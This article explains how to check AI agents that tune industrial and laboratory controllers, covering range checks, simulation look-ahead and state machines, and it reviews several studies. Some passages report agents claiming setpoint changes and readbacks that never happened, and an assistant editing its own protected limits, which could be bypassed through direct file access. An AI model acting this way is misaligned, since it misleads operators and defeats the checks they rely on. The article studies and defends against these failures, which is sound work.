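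A joint rule also affects how the program writes the values. Suppose an AI proposes moving from K = 0.02 and Tᵢ = 30 s to K = 0.13 and Tᵢ = 300 s. Both pairs are permitted, but if the program writes the gain first, the controller briefly runs with K = 0.13 and Tᵢ = 30 s, which is unstable, and it stays there if the connection then fails. The program should either write both numbers in a single operation or change the integral time first. To reverse the move, it should change the gain first.

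Gains need a step limit as well. The tank's formula multiplies the accumulated error by K, so if the tank is steady at 70 °C and K changes from 0.05 to 0.13 in one write, the heater jumps from 42% to full power. The temperature peaks near 76 °C before the controller brings it back down. If K changes by only 0.01 at a time, each change moves the heater by about 8% of full power.

### A joint check on a fusion ion source

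Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents*, used a joint check on real equipment. Their ion sources belong to EXL-50U, a fusion experiment in China, where they produce the particle beams that heat the plasma. Each firing, or shot, takes three to five minutes including the readout. After a shot, a language model studies the recorded signals and the recent history and proposes five settings for the next one. A separate program accepts the proposal only if it meets the following limits:

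| Setting | Permitted range | Largest change per shot |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration voltage | 5–45 kV | 5 kV |
| Filament voltage | 5–12 V | 0.5 V |
| Arc voltage | 70–130 V | 5 V |
| Gas flow (standard cm³ per minute) | 100–700 | 50 |
| Suppression voltage | 0–3,200 V | no separate limit |

The suppression voltage, which holds back stray electrons, must also be between 4% and 10% of the acceleration voltage. A suppression voltage of 3 kV and an acceleration voltage of 10 kV are each within range, but together they break this rule because the limit at 10 kV is 1 kV. The program also rejects any combination that falls in an exclusion region, a set of settings associated with past electrical breakdowns.

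The program never alters a proposal. When it rejects one, it tells the language model which rule was broken, and the model may try again. After three failed candidates for the same shot, the system calls the operator. Moving each value to the nearest permitted one instead would be risky when the settings interact. If the tank had only a separate range for each setting, a proposal of K = 0.15 with Tᵢ = 20 s would become K = 0.13 with Tᵢ = 30 s, and the correction would produce an unstable pair.

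The limits come from different sources. Shi and colleagues took the ranges from the permissions in the PLC, because past shots covered less than the equipment allows. The AI agent compiled the exclusion regions from breakdown records. These regions are frozen while the program checks a shot, so the agent can't adjust them to fit a proposal. The check would not cover a region that the agent overlooked, but the ranges and step limits would still apply. In *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI*, Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues (2026) took the limits for a laboratory measurement system from the instrument manuals. A fixed program in that system checks every setpoint and sweep range that the AI proposes, and people confirm high-risk actions.

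Shi and colleagues obtained a beam in 355 of 409 shots (86.80%) on five ion sources. An operator watched throughout but did not approve each shot. On the four sources with comparable records, the agent's rate was 86.11%, compared with 83.83% when operators chose the settings. The operators' shots came from different periods and had different objectives, so the comparison is better evidence that the AI performed similarly than that it performed better. The beam rate is also weak evidence of how well the check worked. Shi and colleagues don't report how many proposals the check rejected, and they list logging its results as a next step.

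Even a perfect check on settings couldn't have guaranteed a beam. In three consecutive shots with identical settings, the acceleration current was 41.54 A, then zero, then 33.65 A. The condition of the electrodes and the vacuum changes from shot to shot, and no sensor measures it fully. Shi and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the rules they wrote down. The check doesn't cover sensor faults, errors in its own configuration or unmodelled effects. A hardware interlock has the final authority to shut the source down.

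### OSPREY at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a particle accelerator that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has more than 230,000 channels, each of which holds a reading or a setting. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant there that wrote and ran a script to move magnets through their range while measuring the beam. The script stepped each device through 30 positions in each direction. A person can approve such a script, but a program is better suited to checking every value it writes.

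The assistant uses a software framework called OSPREY. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) describes a mediation layer that checks every write before it reaches the equipment. The layer checks that the channel is on a permitted list, that the value is within bounds and that changes are not too frequent.

OSPREY's *Architecture Overview* describes an example in which an operator asks for 0.5 A more current in a magnet that steers the beam. The assistant finds the channel, reads the present value of 1.2 A and proposes 1.7 A. OSPREY then checks that a master switch allows writing at all and that 1.7 A meets the channel's minimum, maximum and step limits. It asks the operator to approve the change only after these checks pass, so operators don't have to review proposals that the program would reject. Facilities can turn approval off for some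 tools, but the Advanced Light Source requires it for every write.

According to OSPREY's *Add a Connector*, writing is off by default, and a facility can block every channel missing from its limits file. The connector, which communicates with the equipment, applies the limits again to every write that goes through it. This second check matters for scripts because the earlier limit check covers only the assistant's direct write command.

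The framework has two gaps that would matter for the tank. Its documented limits apply to one channel at a time, so they can't express a rule such as K ≤ 0.001 Tᵢ. It also writes changes to several channels one after another by default, although a facility can supply its own connector that writes them together.

In the code for version 0.11.5, OSPREY blocks a write if the limit check finds a violation. But if the check itself fails with an unexpected error, the program logs a warning and writes the value anyway, which a comment in the code calls "fail-open". A safety check should normally fail closed, blocking any change it can't evaluate. The system of Shi and colleagues does this when a critical signal is missing, for example, by holding back the next shot and requesting an operator. The drawback of failing closed is that a damaged limits file would stop all tuning. For the tank, this matters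 little because the controller would continue with its present gain and setpoint.

### Accepted commands that change nothing

A value that passes every check may still not take effect. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent access to a machine that builds mirrors from alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each at most a few nanometres thick. The agent wrote complete recipes and started them through software tools. The researchers recorded 16 defects, many of them in the link between the agent and the machine.

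The machine's software accepted one command format that looked valid, but then discarded the command without an error or a log entry, so the caller would believe that a power supply was on while it stayed off. The software also reported success as soon as it accepted a request. If an interlock blocked the action afterwards, the refusal appeared only in the event log. In the first run on the real machine, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but their readings were out of date, so the agent could not tell that the plasma needed for coating had never formed. Penkov, standing at the machine, saw the problem and ordered a stop.

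If the connection is lost before a reply arrives, the command may already have taken effect, and sending it again could toggle a valve twice. The software at this machine therefore repeats only read requests, and the caller must check the machine's state before deciding what to do next.

Reading a value back after writing it catches some of these failures. OSPREY offers three levels of confirmation: none, a reply from the control system that it has processed the write, or a fresh reading that must match the written value within a tolerance. The reply is the default and takes roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds. The fresh reading takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and OSPREY's documentation recommends it for critical settings. In version 0.11.5, a mismatch doesn't reverse the write. OSPREY still reports the write as a success and records the failed verification in a separate field, which the calling program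 has to check.

Reading back the tank's setpoint of 72 °C shows only that the controller has stored the number, not that the heater works. A stronger check is to compare the temperature a few minutes later with the temperature the change should have produced. This check should also include the time stamp on the thermometer reading, since an old reading of 70 °C looks the same as a fresh one.

The checking program has to write the log, because an AI's own account can be wrong. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, agents reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one run, an agent issued no command for more than three hours but reported five changes in that time, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. It saw twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed the difference to the plant. An operator who relied on these reports would have looked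 for a fault in equipment that was working properly.

Some errors pass both the check and the readback. Before the runs on the real machine, Penkov discovered that its configuration had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. The software therefore treated every recipe that opened the "argon" valve as correct, although the recipe would open the nitrogen valve on the machine. Later, a recipe passed validation without warnings because it was well formed, but it produced mirrors whose repeating layers were about 20% too thick. The machine was depositing carbon faster than the laboratory's records showed, and only measurements could reveal the error. The agent used X-ray measurements to correct the thickness, and after two corrections the error was 0.8%.

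### Keeping the check out of the AI's reach

If an AI can edit the checking program or the file that holds its limits, it can widen the limits and then submit a value that passes. It might do this without intending harm, for example if someone asks it to heat the tank faster and raising the maximum step is the shortest way to do so. Du and colleagues advise facilities to enforce physical safety limits in the equipment's own software or in the tools that the agent calls, rather than rely on the agent to observe them.

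Penkov and colleagues enforced their limits in the application that controls the coating machine. An agent's access key belongs to one of three tiers. The lowest tier provides 12 tools for inspecting the machine. The next adds four for validating, uploading, starting and stopping recipes, and the highest adds direct commands to individual devices. A setting for the whole installation can lower every key's tier but can't raise it. The application checks the tier again each time a command arrives. The interlocks apply to the agent's commands as they do to commands from the operators' panels. Their agent had a middle-tier key, so it could run a recipe but couldn't operate a valve directly.

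These protections are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Nobody tried to break them, and Penkov owns the company that sells the software. The researchers disclose both facts and do not claim that the protections would resist an attack.

Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested the value of such enforcement directly, although with a software assistant rather than a physical plant. The assistant had a tool for changing its own configuration. Six protected settings determined, among other things, which folders it could write to, who could send it messages and which network address it used. The researchers wrote 12 requests that could lead to a change to a protected setting. Six named the change, and the other six described only a goal, such as reaching the assistant from a laptop on the same wifi. Every request gave the assistant permission to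 change its settings. They counted attempted changes separately from changes that reached the configuration file.

With no protection, a frontier model saved a protected setting on 25 of 72 requests: 17 of the 36 that named the change and 8 of the 36 that described a goal. Written instructions helped only partly. When they named the six forbidden settings, the model saved none of them on requests that named the change, but still saved one on 10 of the requests that described a goal. When the instructions instead described the forbidden effects, the model saved no protected settings on requests that described a goal, but saved one on 19 of those that named the change. With both sets of instructions, it saved a protected setting on 4 of 36 requests.

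The researchers then put a check into the configuration tool so that it refused protected changes whatever the model had read or been told. They tested it with the frontier model and a much smaller one. The models attempted a protected change 65 times in 167 cases, and none of these changes reached the file. That result is expected because the code refuses such changes by design, but the 65 attempts show that the check was needed.

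The check applies only to changes made through the configuration tool. An assistant that can run system commands could bypass it by editing the configuration file directly. The tool also allowed the assistant to turn on command access, because running commands counted as a capability rather than a limit. Hossain and Mahmud therefore warn against giving the assistant command access wherever people rely on the check.

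A control system can have the same gap. Suppose the tank's checking program rejects every forbidden gain, but the AI runs on a computer that has the PLC's engineering software. The AI could then change the gain or the controller program without going through the check. To prevent this, engineers can let only the checking program write to the PLC, keep its password and limits file on a computer the AI can't access, and configure the network to block any other connection from the AI's side to the PLC.

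## Trying a proposed change on a simulated plant first

A range check tests only the numbers in a proposal. The tank's joint rule accepts K = 0.05 with Tᵢ = 60 s, although those settings heat a cold tank to 103 °C. A program can catch such a proposal by first running it on a simulated plant, a model that computes how the equipment would respond. Engineers often call the model a digital twin if it tracks the real plant's condition.

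### A look-ahead check for the tank

The check has five steps:

1. Copy the plant's present condition into the model. For the tank, this means the latest thermometer reading, the accumulated error and the last 30 seconds of heater commands. The program needs the commands to work out the present temperature, because the reading is 30 seconds old.
2. Give the proposed values to the simulated controller.
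3. Run the model forward for a fixed period, called the look-ahead.
4. Compare every point on the simulated path with fixed limits, such as 95 °C.
5. If the whole path stays within the limits, write the values to the real controller. Otherwise, keep the last accepted values.

If the simulation crashes or can't finish, the program should treat this as a failed check and keep the old values.

The simulation's starting condition matters as much as the limits. Suppose the tank is steady at 70 °C when an AI proposes changing Tᵢ from 600 to 60 s, and the controller carries over its heater power to avoid a jump. A simulation that starts from this state stays at 70 °C, so the check accepts the change. The tank then overheats at its next cold start, which could be a week later. A new gain or integral time stays in use until someone changes it, so the program should also simulate a start from 20 °C.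 That simulation has to cover more than ten minutes of plant time, because the temperature takes almost that long to cross 95 °C.

A simulation can also catch a temperature setpoint that is within its permitted range but out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum, as Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. They recommend telling the language model which limit the simulated path broke and by how much, since simulations take long enough that the model gets only a few attempts. In the system that Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Detection to Action*, the plant's safety system takes over if no proposal passes in the time allowed.

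### Rosenthal's distillation column

Rosenthal built a look-ahead check for the simulated distillation column, where a language-model agent could revise two purity setpoints every five minutes. The column separates two liquids by boiling. The lighter liquid should make up 99% of the product at the top and 1% at the bottom.

For each proposal, the program copies the column's current condition and simulates the next 30 minutes, or six of the agent's cycles. It assumes that the feed, the mixture flowing into the column, keeps its present rate and composition. It then checks the simulated 30 minutes against nine constraints on the purity of both products, the amount of liquid in two vessels, the range of the actuators, and whether the flows and compositions are physically possible. The program flags any violation in the first five minutes separately, because the agent's next proposal would come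 too late to prevent it. The program contains no AI, so anyone with the model and the list of constraints can reproduce its decisions.

Rosenthal compared four configurations:

- PID loops with fixed purity setpoints
- model predictive control (MPC) with fixed purity setpoints
- MPC with setpoints from the agent and no look-ahead check
- MPC with setpoints from the agent and the look-ahead check

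Without the check, the agent accumulated about ten times as much purity error as MPC alone when rejecting disturbances. In a separate test, Rosenthal removed the MPC and let the agent choose setpoints for the PID loops. The agent did worse under every disturbance than the same loops with fixed setpoints.

Much of the worst error came from an ambiguous instruction. The prompt told the agent to minimise the error but didn't make clear that the error was measured from the original targets. When a disturbance pulled the purity away from its target, the agent sometimes adopted the drifting purity as its new target. At one operating point, this happened in 6 of 10 runs after the feed rose by 20%. Adding the check cut the 95th percentile of the error per run from 11.5 to 0.77. With only ten runs, that percentile is practically the error of the worst run, but the median also fell, from 6.4 to 0.49.

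The check limited the drift without reversing it. The agent's early steps away from the target passed because each was harmless for the next 30 minutes. By the time a simulated path broke a limit, the last accepted target, which was all the program could fall back on, had drifted too. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined got back to the original target within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt worked better. Even without the check, it eliminated the drift in all ten runs and reduced the median error to 0.13. But someone had to understand the fault before writing that instruction, whereas the check limited the damage without anyone diagnosing the fault.

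In a larger test of 200 runs with the check, the program blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of these, 534 were blocked because an operating target lay exactly on a safety bound. The target purity for the top product was 99%, which was also the highest the constraints allowed. After a disturbance, the MPC settled up to 0.06 percentage points above the target, and the program treated this as a violation. At one operating point, the program rejected the target itself at the first proposal. It had no earlier accepted value to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended there.

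Rosenthal suggests moving the targets slightly inside the safety bounds, by a margin based on how far the controller overshoots. The tank already has such a margin, because its setpoint is 25 °C below its limit. If the first proposal were rejected, the tank would keep running on its existing settings.

Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 interventions by their effect:

| Effect of the intervention | Number |
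|---|---|
| Corrected a harmful proposal by restoring the proper target | 318 |
| Replaced the proper target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, with no accepted value to fall back on | 51 |

The target lying on the bound caused 534 interventions, and only 56 had any other cause, so at least 262 of the 318 corrections were among those 534.

The corrections helped under normal operating conditions, where the error with the check was equal to or lower than the error without it. But this is weak evidence that the program can tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. In three of the five scenarios under those conditions, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run, whatever their quality, and the column ran as if its targets were fixed.

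### How simulation compares with other checks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several kinds of check on a simulated plant that makes acetone. Language-model agents had to respond to equipment faults, such as a failed pump, before the protection system shut the plant down. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios.

The researchers tested agents with no check, with a second language model as judge, with a simulation, and with fixed rules, alone or combined with a forecast of the consequences. For three of the four language models, checks reduced the number of stops to between 5 and 8. The fourth and smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops without a check, 7 with fixed rules and 15 with a language model as judge. So an unreliable judge can be worse than none, and fixed rules can achieve much of the benefit without a simulation.

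In four scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling and no single action the researchers evaluated could have saved the run. Checking can only select from the proposed actions, so better checking would not have helped there.

In both this study and Rosenthal's, the program tested proposals on an exact copy of the simulated plant, so neither study measures the effect of an inaccurate model.

### Approving a script for a trapped-ion experiment

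In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) used simulation differently, on real equipment. Their laboratory at Duke University holds single charged atoms and molecules in an electric trap and controls them with laser pulses. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the scripts that set the pulses' frequency, strength and timing. A script can contain thousands of hardware operations, too many for a person to check one by one.

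A separate program screens the text of each script for forbidden instructions, then runs the script on simulated hardware. The simulation lists every operation the script would perform, and the program compares each one with the limits for the device it uses. If any operation exceeds a limit, the program blocks the script. If the script uses a device with no listed limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the program blocks the script and refers it to a person.

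The agent cannot operate the most dangerous equipment. The program rejects any script that operates the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

Rosenthal's program predicts how the plant will respond, whereas this one checks only the commands. It doesn't model how the laser light affects the atoms, so it can keep a device within its limits but can't check whether an experiment makes sense. The narrower task is easier to do reliably because it requires an accurate model of the electronics but not of the physics.

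When a script passes, the program issues a token that lets the agent run that exact script once. Any change to the script requires a new token, so the agent cannot get approval for one script and then run another. The program also stores a fingerprint of each approved script, a short code computed from its contents, so that it can issue a new token for an identical script without simulating it again.

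With this system in place, the agent built a five-stage calibration of the trap, with a person advising on one stage. Wang and colleagues then attacked their own safeguards on a second system, at the University of Maryland, using 1,932 scripts and about 250 further tests. The program rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit and approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. Some other approvals fell outside the program's guarantees. The researchers attribute some of these to the operator's configuration and list the rest as gaps they still have to close. They designed the system for an agent that makes mistakes and do not claim that it would stop a determined attacker.

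#### Scripts that depend on measurements

A script can choose its next step based on a measurement, but the simulation has no real atoms to measure. Its light detector always reports zero, so the program reaches only the steps that follow a zero. Suppose a script for the tank holds the heater at full power for ten minutes whenever the reading is below 60 °C. A simulation in which the reading is always 70 °C would never reach that instruction.

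Testing every path soon becomes impractical. Ten measurements with two possible results each give 1,024 paths, and a loop that repeats until a measurement succeeds has no fixed number of paths. Wang and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only for scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements. Their program rejects any scripts it recognises that do depend on them, and their calibrations didn't need scripts of that kind. On a slower plant like the tank, engineers could also check each command as the script issues it, which would cover the paths that the simulation missed.

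#### Approvals that outlive a tightened limit

A stored approval can go out of date. Suppose the program approves a script that sets the tank to 80 °C, and an operator later lowers the maximum setpoint to 75 °C for a new product. The script hasn't changed, so its stored approval still lets it run.

Wang and colleagues rely on the operator to cancel stored approvals after tightening a limit. They decided against re-simulating every stored script after each change because this would take too long during routine tuning. Another option would be to compute the fingerprint from both the script and the limits. Any change to the limits would then cancel the old approvals automatically, and the program would re-simulate a script only when the agent resubmitted it.

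An approval based on a simulation also depends on the plant's condition when the simulation ran. If the tank has cooled since then, the program should run the simulation again before writing the new values.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose an AI proposes warming the tank faster by running the heater at full power for 400 seconds from cold before handing over to the PI controller. In the model, the tank reaches 78 °C and then cools towards 70 °C, so the check accepts the proposal. But if the real tank is only two-thirds full, the heater has less liquid to warm, so the time constant is about 400 seconds instead of 600 and the tank reaches 96 °C before the controller takes over.

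Assuming that the vessel always heats faster than the model would not be a safe correction. Suppose the AI instead proposes K = 0.05 with Tᵢ = 180 s, and the program simulates a cold start under PI control:

| Time constant of the vessel | Peak temperature |
|---|---|
| 400 s | 89 °C |
| 600 s (the model) | 93 °C |
| 900 s | 96 °C |

The slow vessel is the dangerous one here, because its longer warm-up gives the integral more time to wind up. The program therefore has to try each proposal over a range of time constants. In this example, it would reject both the recipe and the new integral time.

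*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tunes the controllers on a production line where a thin material passes from roller to roller under tension. The system first tests each proposed change on a simulation of the line. The change must keep the motor commands within limits, improve performance, and keep the worst error below a set value when the simulation's parameters vary within a given range.

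To measure how misleading a poor model can be, they also designed a controller on a model with deliberately wrong values, including friction a third too low. The typical tension error was 0.38 N in that model but 2.36 N on the "real" line, itself a more accurate simulation. After two rounds of adjustment, the error on the "real" line fell to 1.04 N, even though the program had checked each change on the wrong model. A poor model can therefore help improve a controller while giving a badly wrong estimate of the remaining error.

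Models learned from data can also be unreliable when a proposal takes the plant into conditions that are rare in the records. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) studied learned models of treatment plants, where poor control of the air supply can release nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. It examined 187 unsafe actions that had passed the model's safety check. An additional check simulated each action again, splitting the period wherever the controls or the inflow changed, and rejected the action if the two simulations differed on whether it was safe. This caught 93 of the 187 actions and missed the other 94.

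Several checks can all accept the same error if they use the same faulty model. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026), which uses simulation to test a framework combining language models with digital twins, warns of this and recommends calibrating the simulation against independent physical measurements. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers automated laboratories, recommends comparing predictions with results throughout operation. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues suggests making this comparison while a slow change is still under way.

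The tank's faster warm-up shows how that could work. The model takes 323 seconds to reach 70 °C at full power, but the two-thirds-full vessel takes only 216. Even with the thermometer's delay, the reading would pass 70 °C after 246 seconds, more than two minutes before the planned handover. A program that detected the difference could switch off the heater in time.

### Disturbances and harm after the look-ahead

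A look-ahead also needs an assumption about what will happen around the plant. Rosenthal's program simulates a constant feed. If the feed changes a minute after the check, the accepted setpoints have not been tested with the new feed. On the column, the next check comes within five minutes and uses the new feed. A controller gain might stay in place for months, so its check should include the disturbances that engineers expect over that time, such as a cold room or a change in the amount of liquid.

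Harm can also begin after the simulated period ends. If the tank is at 70 °C and a proposal holds the heater at full power, a four-minute simulation ends at 93 °C with no limit broken. The tank would pass 95 °C about 25 seconds later.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve this by restricting where the path can end. Their program accepts a command only if it can plan a path from the resulting state to a terminal safe set, which contains states from which a known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. If it can't find a new path for a later command, it follows the rest of the last safe one. For the tank, the terminal safe set could be temperatures below 80 °C with the original PI settings restored. The path in the example ends at 93 °C, so the program would reject it.

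The same method accounts for errors in the model by setting stricter limits for later predictions, which are less certain. For the tank, the simulated temperature might have to stay below 94 °C for the first minute but below 90 °C after ten minutes. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the plant then stays within its real limits with a chosen probability, if their assumptions about the model hold. They demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum.

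A terminal condition might not have stopped the drift on Rosenthal's column, because each early proposal led to a stable state within all nine constraints and the danger came from later proposals. A limit on the total change from a value that a person chose, like the one in the tank's range check, would have stopped the agent after a few steps, however harmless each step looked in the simulation.

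## State machines that decide when a change may take effect

A new gain can be safe or troublesome depending on when it takes effect. Raising the tank's gain while the liquid is steady at 70 °C disturbs very little, but the same change halfway through a warm-up alters a controller whose integral term is still growing. Range checks and simulations test the values an AI proposes, and a state machine can also control when those values take effect and what happens if they work badly.

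### States, events and guards

A state machine has a set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a set of events Σ and a transition function

δ(q, σ) = q′

which gives the next state q′ when event σ occurs in state q. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), let δ be partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs of state and event. Their simplest example is a factory machine that is idle, working or down. It can break down only while working, so δ has no value for a breakdown in the idle state.

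Engineers often give a transition a guard, which is a condition that must be true for the transition to happen. A guard that must be true before equipment can start, such as liquid covering a tank's heater, is called a permissive.

A latch is a state that persists after its cause has gone. Suppose a fault holds the tank's heater at full power and the separate switch cuts it off at 90 °C. A latch keeps the heater off until a person manually resets it. Without one, the switch would close again as soon as the tank cooled, and the tank's temperature would cycle around 90 °C until someone noticed or the switch wore out.

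### Two machines for the tank

One machine holds the plant's modes. The heater is off in idle and tripped, and the PI controller runs in heating and holding.

| Mode | Event | Guard | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | A person presses start | Liquid covers the heater | Heating |
| Heating | The reading has stayed within 1 °C of the setpoint for 5 minutes | None | Holding |
| Holding | The reading is more than 5 °C from the setpoint | None | Heating |
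| Heating or holding | A person presses stop | None | Idle |
| Idle, heating or holding | Trip | None | Tripped |
| Tripped | A person presses reset | The cause has gone and the reading is below 80 °C | Idle |

The trip has no guard because nothing should be able to delay it. A reset leads to idle rather than heating, so a person also has to press start before the tank warms up again.

The other machine follows a proposal for new gains.

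| State | Event | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The checks finish | The range check and the simulation both passed | Checked |
| Proposed | The checks finish | Either check failed or reached no verdict | Rolled back |
| Checked | The program starts a trial | The tank has been in holding for 10 minutes and no other proposal is on trial | On trial |
| Checked | One hour passes | None | Rolled back |
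| On trial | 30 minutes pass | The reading is within 0.5 °C of the setpoint | Committed |
| On trial | 30 minutes pass | The reading is further from the setpoint | Rolled back |
| On trial | The reading is more than 3 °C from the setpoint, the tank leaves holding, or a person cancels | None | Rolled back |

A proposal that never reached a trial has nothing to restore, so rolling it back only closes it. Gains change only while the tank is in holding. A trip takes the tank out of holding and so cancels any trial. If a trip and the end of the 30 minutes fall in the same program cycle, the program must process the trip first, or it would commit gains that may have caused the trip.

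Submitting a proposal is the only event the AI can cause. No transition leads out of the committed or rolled-back states, so the AI can revive an old proposal only by resubmitting it, and the proposal must pass the checks again.

### A good proposal and a bad one

Suppose the tank recovers slowly whenever a worker adds cold liquid, and the AI proposes raising K from 0.05 to 0.08 while leaving Tᵢ at 600 s. The proposal passes the range check and the simulation, including a simulated cold start, and moves to the checked state. It waits there until the tank has been in the holding state for ten minutes.

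The program then saves the old gains and the accumulated error, which is 5,000 °C·s. Writing the new gain by itself would raise the heater from 42% to 67% at once, so the program also replaces the stored error with

I = Tᵢ (u/K − e)

where K and Tᵢ are the new values, u is the present heater fraction and e is the present error. With u = 0.417 and e = 0, I is 3,125 °C·s, and the heater stays at 42%. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. The program has to write the gain and the stored error in a single operation. Controllers that compute only the change to their last command don't need the correction.

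The program raises the setpoint by 1 °C because the trial would show little about the new gain if nothing changed. The reading settles at 71 °C within a few minutes. After half an hour, the program commits the proposal and returns the setpoint to 70 °C.

Now suppose instead that deposits on the thermometer have lengthened its delay from 30 to 90 seconds. Nobody has noticed, because the original gains still work. The AI proposes K = 0.12 with Tᵢ = 600 s. These values satisfy the joint rule and are stable in the simulation, which still assumes a 30-second delay, but on the real tank any gain above about 0.087 is now unstable.

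When the program raises the setpoint to 71 °C, the temperature starts to swing, with each full swing more than twice as large as the one before. Just under nine minutes into the trial, the reading passes 74 °C and the program rolls the proposal back. The temperature has stayed more than 20 °C below the tank's limit throughout.

The heater is at only 8% when the program restores the old values. If the program wrote back the old gains, the 70 °C setpoint and the saved 5,000 °C·s together, the heater would jump to 22%. A heater can tolerate that, but some valves and pumps can't. Setting the stored error to about 3,400 °C·s, the value given by the formula for I, avoids the jump. But leaving it there would give the tank too little heat, and the temperature would fall several degrees below 70 °C. The program can start from 3,400 and move the stored error back to 5,000 over the next two minutes.

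After a trip, the heater is off, so there is no power to match. The program restores the old gains and sets the stored error to zero, because an old value would add to windup during the next warm-up.

### Events that no supervisor can block

Designing such tables by hand works for a tank, but a designer can easily overlook a sequence of events that leads to a dangerous state. In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham developed a theory for finding these sequences systematically. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) reports that one reviewer responded that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and that the main paper was published only by the third journal to consider it.

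In this theory, a supervisor is a program that watches events and can block some of them. It can block the start of a trial. It can't block a breakdown, a lost network connection or a worker pouring cold liquid into the tank. Let L be the set of all event sequences that the plant can produce, and let S be the set of sequences that the engineers want to allow, including every sequence's beginnings. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can hold the plant to exactly S if, and only if, the following condition is met:

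for every sequence s in S and every unblockable event σ, if sσ is in L, then sσ is in S

The condition means that no step the supervisor is unable to block may lead from an allowed sequence to a forbidden one. If the condition fails, the supervisor cannot block the final step, so it has to block an earlier one.

Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can shut every door except one, which lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, the supervisor cannot keep them apart. It therefore has to prevent that arrangement, even though the animals are still in separate rooms.

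The tank has a similar problem if the program that manages trials runs on a separate computer. Suppose the engineers require that trial gains never run unless the program can withdraw them. Losing the connection during a trial breaks this rule, because the command to restore the old gains can no longer reach the controller. The supervisor can't prevent a lost connection, so it has to refuse to start any trial, even when the connection is working.

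Changing the equipment would help here, but better checking of proposals would not. If the PLC keeps a copy of the old gains and restores them by itself after 60 seconds without a signal, and the engineers accept that delay, a lost connection no longer breaks the rule and trials can go ahead.

A supervisor can refuse early without being needlessly strict, because Ramadge and Wonham showed that the enforceable behaviours within S always include a largest one. Their *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding this largest behaviour. Their *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* gave a method for computing it, which starts from S and repeatedly removes anything that an unblockable event could take outside what remains.

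Computing time grows moderately with the number of states, but the number of states grows very fast with the size of the plant. The tank's two machines have 4 × 5 = 20 combined states. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million. Much of the later research has been on ways to avoid listing them all.

A supervisor in the original theory can only permit or forbid events, but a trip makes something happen. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) extends the theory so that a supervisor can force certain events ahead of others. The rollback needs forcing because a worker might add cold liquid during a trial and push the tank out of holding. A supervisor that could only forbid events would have to refuse every trial to keep new gains from running outside holding, but one that can force the rollback before anything else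 happens can allow trials. Wonham and colleagues point out that engineers can also represent forcing within the original theory.

### Recovery plans from language models

A state machine can also limit an AI that chooses the plant's next mode. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) gave language models randomly generated state machines and asked for a path from a faulty state to normal operation. According to the abstract, there were 180 machines, with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 transitions. The models received each machine as a list of the states reachable from each state. A program checked the proposed path against this list and rejected it if any step was missing. The model could then try up to five more times.

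GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini found a valid path in every case, usually at the first attempt. A small Llama model did much worse. On machines with 20 or 25 states, only 30% of its paths were valid even after the retries, and it often repeated paths it had been told to avoid. The shortest valid paths averaged only two or three steps, so the results provide little evidence about long recoveries. A conventional search program would also find the shortest path on machines of this size almost instantly. Vyas and colleagues accept this point for real plants in their tutorial, and advise against using a language model where existing rules already cover the recovery.

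After the fifth retry, the experiment kept the model's last path even if it was invalid. This was harmless because no plant was attached. In Vyas and Mercangöz's general design, a conservative fallback or a person takes over instead.

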